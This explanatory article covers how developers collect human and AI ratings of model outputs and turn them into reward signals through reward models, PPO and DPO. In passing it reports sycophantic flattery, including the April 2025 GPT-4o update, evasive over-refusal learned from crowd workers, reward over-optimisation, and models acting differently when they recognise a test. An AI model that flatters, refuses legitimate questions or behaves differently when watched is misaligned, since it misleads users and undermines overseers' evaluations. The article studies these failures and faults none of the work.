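# How human and model-based assessments of AI behaviour are gathered and used in training and release

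## What is an assessment of AI behaviour, and what is it used for?

An assessment of AI behaviour is a judgement that a person or another model makes about something an AI system wrote or did, and that a developer records and uses. Examples include a contractor marking the better of two chatbot answers, a user clicking a thumbs-down icon, and a language model scoring ten thousand transcripts overnight against written instructions. Assessments cover whether the system helps, tells the truth, refuses what it should refuse, keeps a decent tone and follows instructions. Developers use them to train systems and to help decide whether a system is fit to release.

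A program can often check a sum or a piece of code without a judge. Most other answers are hard to check this way because nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from them, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on training from human feedback. But people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one, which Lambert considers far easier than producing a good one.

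### From text predictor to assistant

A user gives a language model some text, called the prompt, and the model returns a response. The model is first trained at length to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which reliably does little more than continue text. Given a question about tax, it may well produce more questions about tax, because pages on the web often look like that. Large language models also often invent facts, produce toxic text or ignore the request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute these problems to the difference between predicting the next word of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

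Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This score is the reward signal. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of intended behaviour) and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished assistant behaves.

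In imitation learning, a model learns only from good examples, but in reinforcement learning it also learns from its own bad attempts, which a person or an automated system has to grade.

### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a user plans to resign from her job and put her savings into a business that posts subscribers a houseplant every month. She asks an assistant for its opinion of her plan, which prices each box at £20 but, two pages later, lists costs of £12 for the plant and pot and £11 for the courier. The business would lose £3 on every box. In an honest response, the assistant calculates the loss and advises her to keep her job until she can raise the price or find a cheaper courier. In a flattering response, it praises her vision, calls the market promising and offers to help with a logo. Researchers call the second behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering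 them at the expense of the truth or of their own interest.

- A rater, meaning a person who judges model outputs, reads both responses and records which is better. The record is a preference comparison, and as Lambert points out it marks the chosen response only as better than the alternative, so a rater with two flattering responses would still have to pick one.
- A reward model, which has learned from many such comparisons, gives each response a number, higher for the one that raters would probably choose.
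- A model judge is a language model with instructions to compare, score or classify another model's output. It takes in the pair together with a question or a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted, in which one line might be "identifies errors in the plan's figures") and returns a verdict.
- A release evaluation is a test of a candidate model whose result should inform the decision to release it. The two finished responses are no use here: testers put the user's prompt, and perhaps several hundred like it, to the candidate and count how often it flatters.

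### Who assesses

Paid raters supply much of the raw material. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. The contractors wrote exemplary answers, ranked the models' outputs and carried out the main evaluations at the end. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also engages crowd workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists their work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release.)

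Experts are scarcer. Before OpenAI launches a new model, experienced staff talk with it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". For its most capable models, people inside and outside the company also try to provoke harmful behaviour before launch, a practice developers call red teaming. Users give feedback as they use a model, by clicking thumbs up or down or by choosing between two responses. Lambert notes that some applications use those choices in training, while others use them only to compare models.

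During training, AI models assess behaviour by comparing and scoring responses. Before release, they can run an automated behavioural audit, in which one model creates many scenarios for the model under test and a model judge scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 reports audits that covered thousands of transcripts.

The practice in its present form is less than a decade old. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a reward model on their choices. It took 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general written instructions, and their raters preferred the responses of a post-trained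 model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In December 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, in *Constitutional AI*, had a model choose which of two responses to a harmful prompt better fitted a written principle, while people still judged helpfulness. By 2025 and 2026 it was common to combine human and model judgements. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 was trained with reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training text. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback where no program can verify an answer. Some methods combine human and model judgements in a single reward. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026),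 a model learns to write rubrics and is rewarded mainly when a rubric ranks two reports as human raters did, and to a lesser extent for a model judge's opinion of the rubric. The training set for the judging model in *EnGRICH* (2026) contains 12,000 comparisons with human-written critiques and 48,000 with only the outcome, and another model writes the reference rubrics. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

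### Why the two uses differ

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, and people can supply only a small fraction of them. Christiano and colleagues made roughly 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro. The agent played through 4 million frames, so there was about one human judgement for every 3,000 frames. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using a reward model trained on those rankings to score the responses.

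Training therefore optimises the assistant against a prediction of human judgement, and a large run may do so millions of times. Raters' careless mistakes do limited harm because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Consistent biases are more harmful. If raters score praise slightly too highly, the reward model will probably do the same, and the assistant can then raise its score on every prompt by praising every plan. The measured score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

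Even faultless judgements may not prevent this. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, with minor exceptions using a program that read the game's true score. In Pong, a simple video game of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned part of the goal from early play, but the agent later played in ways that the comparisons never covered.

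A release evaluation ends in a report, which people read. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, teams at Anthropic wrote up what they had found about specific dangerous capabilities, a separate internal team criticised the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which safety standard the model required. Readers in that position can distrust a figure, order another test, or give weight to an expert's unease that nobody has managed to express as a number. This leaves room for evidence that is slow, expensive and partly in prose, none of which suits a reward signal. (It also leaves room for being fooled. A model may recognise that it is under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a reader of the report would see only its conduct under those conditions.)

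The standard can also change between training and evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user in training, but asked raters in the final evaluations to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about".

In practice, training and evaluation are not fully separate. Developers test snapshots of a model throughout training, as Anthropic did with both Opus models, and a team that keeps whichever version scores best has begun, slightly, to train on its evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final imitation-trained model partly by its reward-model score. Their 40 contractors also both produced training data and evaluated the models, so a blind spot in the group could have caused flaws in the training data that the evaluation then missed. To check, the researchers hired raters who had produced none of the training data. They preferred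 the post-trained models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group, which is decent evidence against overfitting to that group's tastes but doesn't rule out a blind spot that both groups shared.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose five raters compare the two responses about the houseplant business. The plan is several pages long, they have a few minutes for each task, and none of them does the subtraction. All five choose the flattering response, which is warm and well organised, and five more raters would probably do the same. The measurement is highly reliable, meaning that repeating it with other raters gives the same result. But it has very little validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it was intended to, because the raters chose the response that was more pleasant to read when the developer wanted to learn which one serves the user better.

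Researchers can estimate reliability from the ratings alone by having several people rate the same item. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, screened raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, where choosing at random between two responses would give about 50. A separate group who had taken no screening test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so agreement is not a reliable sign of care or skill. Different assessment methods can also agree and be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI's offline tests and user trials both favoured a GPT-4o update that proved markedly sycophantic.

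Checking whether ratings are valid requires evidence from outside them, such as the correct arithmetic, a specialist's opinion, or news of how the business fared. When there is no such evidence, as is often the case, one can only ask whether the raters were answering the question the developer had in mind. Ouyang and colleagues identified two reasons their raters might not be. The raters had not written the prompts, so they could misread what the user wanted. The researchers had also asked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class, which are presumably easier to answer consistently but cover less of what people mean by harm.

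Letting users judge the answers to their own prompts would deal with the misreading, but it would risk encouraging sycophancy. Lambert passes on a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also compare the responses, given this risk. The owner of the houseplant plan knows better than any contractor what she was asking, but she is also the person most likely to be swayed by praise for it.

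Bai and colleagues describe a failure of validity that affected a trained assistant. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant became evasive as a result. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The workers may have been perfectly consistent, but they were rewarding avoidance, while the researchers wanted an assistant that would decline and explain why. When comparing the next set of models, the researchers instead told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

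## How do developers collect ratings from people?

Developers mostly hire raters through outside firms and publish little about the work. The most detailed recent account is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on a leak. It reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and a number of real prompts, and he spoke to someone who works with them. He quoted none of the prompts, to protect his sources. OpenAI told him that it filters conversations for personal information before contractors see them, which supports the outline of the story, if not every detail. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* summarise the same investigation,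 so they don't independently confirm it.

### One task in Project Lily

A contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The contractor can't see the username, but sometimes sees a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which outlines what the user has used the chatbot for and may include where they live.

A contractor rating ChatGPT responses reads the prompt, writes a summary of what the user seems to want, then critiques several responses and scores them from 1 to 7. The summary may help a supervisor tell a misreading from a difference of taste, since the contractor didn't write the prompt and may have misread it.

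According to one of the guides, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and reads as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors mark responses down for sycophancy, too many emojis, what the guides call "AI-speak", and any pretence of being human. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

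Suppose the houseplant plan arrived as a task. A contractor who followed the guide would give a low score to the response that praised the owner's vision. But Tom's Hardware reports that contractors don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and the loss on each box is not an obvious one. A response with a sober tone that also missed the loss could therefore score well. (Tom's Hardware guesses that other teams check facts separately, which seems likely.)

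One contractor also said that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another. A 5 given in June may therefore reflect different instructions from a 5 given in September. If OpenAI pooled these ratings, a change in its guidelines would look like disagreement about the answers.

### Scores, comparisons and ties

Lambert considers the choice between scores and comparisons the largest decision in collecting this kind of data. Developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any scores as supplementary information.

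Unlike comparisons, scores can show that both responses are poor, as when a rater gives two flattering responses a 2 and a 3. But people use scales differently, so one rater's 5 may be another's 6. To reduce this problem, a developer can have the same person score every response to a prompt and then convert the scores into comparisons, because a response scored 6 ranks above one scored 4 however generous the rater is. Lambert describes a simple method, used for the public dataset UltraFeedback, that pairs the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a lower-scoring one chosen at random.

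In the most common format, the rater compares two responses, A and B, on a single preference scale. On a five-point scale, 1 means A is much better, 3 is a tie, and 5 means B is much better. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the rater has to favour one response.

Whether raters can declare a tie affects how reliable the result is. Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, and 20 clearly prefer A, 10 clearly prefer B and 70 see no difference. If ties are allowed, A wins by 20 to 10. If they aren't, the 70 have to guess, and the average result is 55 to 45. The expected margin is still ten votes, but the guesses will typically shift it by about eight votes in either direction, which could easily erase A's advantage. However, a tie option lets raters avoid reading two long answers closely, and some of the 70 may have a faint preference that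 they would reveal only if they had to choose.

Developers discard much of the detail these scales record. In Anthropic's early work, as in other projects, researchers reduced the eight points to "A" or "B" before training the reward model, so strong and slight preferences counted the same.

Raters can also rank more than two responses at once. When OpenAI sought the public's views on its Model Spec, each participant ranked four responses to a prompt by personal preference. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, though the participant has to read only four responses.

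Some developers also ask raters for written reasons. Project Lily's contractors write critiques, and Anthropic's early interface had room for notes and for a rating of the whole conversation. Reasons take time to write and are hard to turn into a number. Lambert lists natural-language feedback among the richer signals that researchers have explored less because it complicates collection, though EnGRICH is an exception. Even when developers don't train on the reasons, they can use them to check the raters. For example, a rater might prefer the honest answer about the houseplants "because it is shorter". The choice is right, but the reason has nothing to do with the plan, and a supervisor who saw only the choice would miss this.

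### Longer conversations, and who should judge them

When a conversation has several turns, developers usually collect a preference only on the final reply, but they can also collect one at every turn. In that case, the rater picks the better of two replies, the conversation continues from that reply, and the rater picks again. A ten-turn conversation can produce ten training examples, but they aren't independent, because one person made all the choices on one topic and each choice determined what came next. Lambert warns that developers have to handle such data carefully to avoid biasing it.

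When people judge every turn of a conversation, the person writing the prompts more or less has to be the judge, since the conversation has to continue in real time. This is awkward if writers tend to reward flattery. Having different people write and judge removes some of that temptation. It also lets the developer choose prompts for their coverage and lets raters compare finished responses without a live model.

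In Project Lily, users write the prompts and contractors judge the replies, so the contractor has to guess what the user meant. The memories summary makes guessing easier by showing the contractor, a stranger, more of the user's life.

### What different raters can see

Contractors supply some ratings, and users supply many more. Volunteers also vote on public sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where they enter a prompt, compare two models' answers, and choose one or declare a tie.

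| Rater | What the rater sees | What the rater is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Another person's prompt, several responses and the developer's instructions | What the user meant, and errors that take expertise or a long time to find |
| Paid specialist | Much the same, but in a field the specialist knows | How the answer reads to a beginner, and errors outside the field |
| User pressing thumbs up or down | One response to the user's own request | What a better response would have looked like, and errors that surface later |
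| User shown two answers | Two responses to the user's own request, in the middle of a task | Flaws that both answers share |
| Arena volunteer | Two models' answers to the volunteer's own prompt | Whether the answer would have held up in real use, if the prompt was only a test |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons are cheap and reach enormous numbers of people, but they leave out most of what a developer would like to know. A thumbs-down could mean that the answer was wrong, that the model refused, or that the user disliked a true answer. People who click may also differ from those who don't. Developers can still train on these clicks without pairing them up. Lambert gives the example of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm designed for single responses labelled only good or bad.

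A user's choice between two answers shown side by side may be almost meaningless. To show how noisy this data can be, Lambert reproduces a pair of answers ChatGPT once offered him that had very similar content. The interface can also affect ratings. Users may think a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers) is less intelligent if it replies too quickly, even though they want faster answers. Lambert says researchers have not studied such effects well, and he calls interface design more of an art than a science.

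Unlike the other sources, Arena makes its results public. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to do well there, and so to tune their models to visitors' tastes.

Specialists can find errors that other raters would miss, but their time is expensive and developers often want them to write material as well as judge it. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering advanced questions, including one on methods for testing variants in human DNA. Each answer took about two hours on average, so it cost around $200 in wages. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions. Specialists also write the rubrics that models use to grade other models.

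### How developers buy ratings

A developer without its own raters hires a data company to recruit and manage them. Lambert, who describes the process from the buyer's side, compares it to buying scarce Nvidia chips, where connections matter. Data companies have too few good raters to meet demand, so they favour customers with large budgets and famous names, and a newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win a customer. Some have delivered the agreed data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

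Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, which are usually detailed documents with many priorities and borderline cases. The best-known public example is the set OpenAI released for InstructGPT, the models in Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 study. In it, the researchers told raters whether to put helpfulness or truthfulness first and which kinds of harm to look for. Judging by published accounts, Project Lily's guides focus much more on manner, perhaps because by 2026 most of the responses were competent enough that they differed mainly in tone.

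Lambert gives the example of a fairly small six-week contract worth about $500,000. At the wage reported for Project Lily, that sum would pay for at most 10,000 hours of rating, and the vendor's share would reduce that number. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. The developer uses the first weeks for calibration, checking the raters' work to find where the instructions failed and correcting them. It expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

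Developers collect preference data on a tight schedule because it becomes less useful as models change. Models differ in their habits and mistakes, so raters' choices are most useful when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. Researchers call such data on-policy. A developer therefore can't rely on stockpiling comparisons for next year's model. It also can't easily postpone a delivery, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and a buyer has to book raters for mathematics or coding well in advance. Everything that will use the data has to be ready before the first batch arrives.

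An inexperienced team may reach the last weeks of collecting ratings without having improved its model, and it then has to keep paying raters to compare responses from a model it no longer trusts. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a finished model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business. Many newer or smaller teams use feedback from AI models or a ready-made reward model instead of human data.

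### Pay and working conditions

A developer may rely on several other companies to recruit and pay its raters. International Business Times reports that a firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the contractors for Project Lily and another, Mercor, pays them. One contractor said the work paid more than $50 an hour and was largely repetitive.

Conditions elsewhere can be harsher. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a Guardian report on the thousands of people who rate and moderate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One worker described anxiety and panic attacks from the pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and said her employer offered no mental health support. Longreads excerpted a screenwriter's account of being abruptly taken on and dismissed by seven projects on four platforms between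 February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

These individual accounts may not be typical, but the conditions they describe probably affect the ratings as well as the raters. Ten minutes may not be enough to check a long answer. If a project dismisses its raters without warning, it loses what they learned in calibration. Low pay and time pressure also make it more tempting to click at random or let a chatbot do the task.

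In two sentences of the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists what crowd workers do and says it will work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and are committed to safe workplaces regardless of location. It adds that its procurement contracts set out wellness standards for crowd workers. The passage doesn't give wages, the number of workers or a list of countries. Anthropic used almost the same wording in its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, but with a different name for the contract.

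### Privacy and consent

Real conversations make good test material because they contain what users actually ask, including things they would not tell a stranger. Cox found that some Project Lily prompts included sensitive personal information, and that some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself.

OpenAI's main technical protection is a model called Privacy Filter. The company released a version of it publicly in April 2026. The model marks personal details in eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A placeholder then replaces each one. OpenAI reports that, on a corrected version of a public benchmark, the filter caught 98.08 per cent of the personal details, and 96.79 per cent of what it marked was correct.

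If the filter misses about 2 per cent of such details, and each miss is independent, at least one detail would get through in about 18 per cent of conversations that contain ten. The true figure for Project Lily could be higher or lower, because OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of the filter and real chats differ from benchmark text. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts, and describes it as "not an anonymization tool".

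Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave in a lot of personal information, because none of the eight categories covers an illness, a divorce or a quarrel at work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) points out that a sentence with no obvious identifier can still reveal who someone is when a person reads it with the surrounding text. Under the guides, contractors are supposed to escalate any task that contains personal information, but by then they have already read it.

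ChatGPT's setting for model improvement is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and education accounts. A user can turn it off, but this protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated in March 2026). Temporary chats are not used to improve models. Deleting a chat removes it from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless the company has already removed identifying details and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for legal or security reasons.

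OpenAI discloses on its help pages that staff and outside service providers may read content to improve models unless the user has opted out, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review. But when Cox asked where the company tells users about human readers, it did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after he had published. Tom's Hardware found that the notice on that page was at least two years old. Users could find the information if they looked for it, but that falls short of informed consent. The person Cox interviewed doubted that users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

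European law may require more. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a September 2025 ruling by the European Court of Justice that a company must inform people before passing on their data, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI had to tell users when it collected their conversations, and removing usernames afterwards does not change that. This is a journalist's interpretation of how the ruling applies to Project Lily, not a court's.

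Other developers also use human reviewers. Google says on its privacy pages that people may review some saved Gemini chats. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews conversations only from users who have turned on a setting that allows it, and that it removes account identifiers first. Tom's Hardware says data sharing is on by default in every consumer chatbot it could think of, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's account.

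Some companies ask people directly for their chat histories and pay for them. Mercor's job advertisement *ChatGPT Power User* offers $100 to people who link their personal ChatGPT history and complete a consent form. Participants can withdraw later, but the research organisation keeps whatever they have already shared.

### What developers disclose

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of training from human feedback. As of 2026, he writes, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One reason is commercial secrecy, and another is that data companies' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. The largest recent public collections are in Nvidia's HelpSteer series.

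*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's (Stanford University, 2025).

Anthropic scored zero for Claude 4 on all three of the index's indicators about data that people create or annotate. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes the company as saying that its human data comes from internal teams and various outside vendors and that further details are proprietary. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index's own team prepared this report, whereas OpenAI and six other companies submitted theirs.

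A company can score zero on an indicator even if it has published some of the relevant information. For the indicator on working conditions, a company has to disclose raters' pay, the main countries where they live and the protections they have. The assessors found that Anthropic had disclosed significant information about protections but nothing on pay. Anthropic had also published its instructions to raters in earlier research, but the assessors gave no credit for this because they could not tell whether the company still used those instructions.

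## How are ratings turned into a training signal?

People can't score responses as fast as a training run produces them, so developers use a reward model instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs of responses a week. At that rate, scoring one response to each of the 31,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' reinforcement learning would take at least ten weeks, and new responses would need scoring as soon as the model changed.

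A reward model usually starts out as a language model, because it has to read the responses. The developer replaces the last step, which would give a probability for each possible next word, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model tends to keep the original model's strengths. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models ten times their size.

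### From choices to numbers

A comparison records only which response won. To get numbers out of it, a developer needs an assumption about how rewards relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, applied to the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent.

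Suppose the reward model gives the honest response about the houseplant business (A) a reward of 1.2 and the flattering one (B) a reward of 0.4. The formula converts this gap of 0.8 into a 69 per cent chance that a rater prefers A. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same chance, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Because raters only compare responses that answer the same prompt, scores for a business plan and a poem aren't strictly comparable.

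Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. In both cases, training pushes the reward of the chosen response up and the other one down, in proportion to the probability that the reward model had given to the losing response. That probability is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B, so the push is more than twice as strong when the rater chose B. This corrects the reward model more when its prediction was wrong, but it also means that a careless click on B has more effect than a careful click on A.

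When only one rater has judged a pair, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two responses' scores gets, so a reward model can become overconfident by memorising its examples. Developers have usually guarded against this by training on the data only once. Malik and colleagues found this precaution less necessary than people had assumed, since eight of their 18 best reward models were trained on the data twice.

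### When raters disagree

Suppose two responses to the owner of the houseplant business both point out that it loses money on each box. Response A does so in three sentences, while response B explains the calculation at length. Sixty per cent of raters always prefer the short response, and the other 40 per cent always prefer the long one. The average loss is lowest when the formula predicts 60 per cent for A, which happens at a gap of about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40).

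The reward model would learn the same gap if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose A six times in ten, so a single model can't distinguish that case from two groups of people with firm and opposite tastes. The developer could preserve the distinction by recording who made each choice and training a separate reward model for each group.

Some patterns of preference don't fit on a single scale. If three equal groups of raters rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred in any pairing. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation of the formula and try to find and remove such conflicts from their data. In early experiments that they describe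 as under-studied, they saw reward models trained on opposed preferences rely instead on irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

### Training the assistant

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores to train the assistant. It makes responses more likely if they score above the assistant's current average and less likely if they score below it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for this.

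Left to itself, the process would push the assistant towards whatever scored highest, however strange. The reward model has learned only from responses of the kind that raters saw, and its scores become less trustworthy as the assistant moves away from them. (A later section covers what happens when quality falls while the score keeps rising.) Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In its standard form, training maximises the average of

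r(response) − β × log(p(response) / p₀(response))

where p is the probability that the assistant now gives to the response, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the assistant's responses, the second term is β times a measure of difference known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so researchers call it the KL penalty.

Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in most of their PPO runs. At that setting, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.15 for a response that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start of the run. This is fairly small compared with the 0.8 gap between the honest and flattering responses above.

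If such training ran to completion, the assistant would give each response a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β). If the starting model was equally likely to write the short and long answers in the earlier example, then with β at 1 the trained assistant would write the short one 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.05, it would write about 3,300 short answers for every long one. Real runs stop well before this point, and many developers rescale their rewards, but the direction is the same. Training can turn a 60-40 split among raters into an assistant that almost always writes the majority's choice, so the other 40 per cent would hardly ever see the answer they prefer.

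### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It uses the formula for the ideal assistant backwards. If rewards determine the assistant's probabilities, then the probabilities also reveal the rewards:

r(response) = β × log(p(response) / p₀(response)) + a constant for the prompt

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels out. The developer can then substitute this expression into the loss from the previous stage and train the assistant directly on the raters' comparisons. In effect, a response's reward is how much more likely training has made the assistant to produce it.

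Suppose that training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With β at 0.05, the implied gap is only 0.07, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.66. Training will keep raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's for a long time. If it fitted the raters' 60-40 split perfectly, it would reach the same ratio of 3,300 to 1 as reinforcement learning, because both methods have the same ideal solution.

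DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning because it doesn't require generating and scoring new responses during training. But the assistant learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets scores for its own latest attempts. Some developers compromise by having a reward model label new responses during training, then applying a DPO-style loss to them.

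In Malik and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised a model's average score on a set of standard tasks from 54.1 to 60.3. PPO did better with the best of their reward models, but only matched DPO with most of the other good ones. PPO is more complicated and improved only modestly on DPO, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model on those tasks. DPO also produces a usable reward model, since the formula above gives a score for any response. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested such implicit reward models alongside ordinary ones.

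### Why the comparisons should come from the current model

Comparisons become less useful as models change. If last year's assistant made arithmetic errors and this year's pads its answers, the old comparisons may still be accurate, but they give little guidance on padding.

There is also a mathematical reason to collect new ratings. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that wrong rewards have almost no effect on training if they apply only to responses the assistant was already very unlikely to write. Effort spent getting those rewards right is presumably wasted too. The problem may be worse with DPO, because the assistant writes nothing during training, and comparisons taken from another model may only adjust the probabilities of texts the assistant would never have produced.

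Developers follow the rule more confidently than the direct evidence warrants. Lambert himself writes that the need for such data "is not well documented". He says the early Claude models and Llama 2 benefited from several rounds of collection and training, which fits the rule, but the extra data would also have helped. He also cites RewardBench 2, which he co-wrote, but its PPO experiments address the related question of whether the reward model and the assistant should have the same origins. The rule doesn't apply to the example answers that people write for imitation learning, since those train a base model and don't contrast good responses with bad ones.

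### Combining several signals

Developers usually train on more than one reward. Rewards can come from learned signals like those OpenAI uses, from programs that check an answer, or from models that grade it against a rubric. Training requires one number per response, and the simplest way to get it is a weighted sum of the rewards.

Return to the honest and flattering responses about the houseplant business, with scores between 0 and 1 on two signals.

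| | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Flattering response | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The honest response scores higher under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second. The order changes when user approval has a weight of 0.25. This threshold is low because the responses differ by 0.6 on user approval but only 0.2 on the main signal, so each unit of weight on approval has three times the effect. A developer who wants to know how much a signal affects the result therefore has to look at how widely its scores vary as well as its weight.

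A small change in the weights can therefore have a large effect on behaviour. Moving a weight from 0.2 to 0.3 reverses the ranking on every prompt whose tipping point lies between those values, and training then pushes the assistant towards the other response on those prompts. OpenAI believes something like this happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks helped weaken the main signal that had been restraining sycophancy.

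### How well tests of reward models predict training

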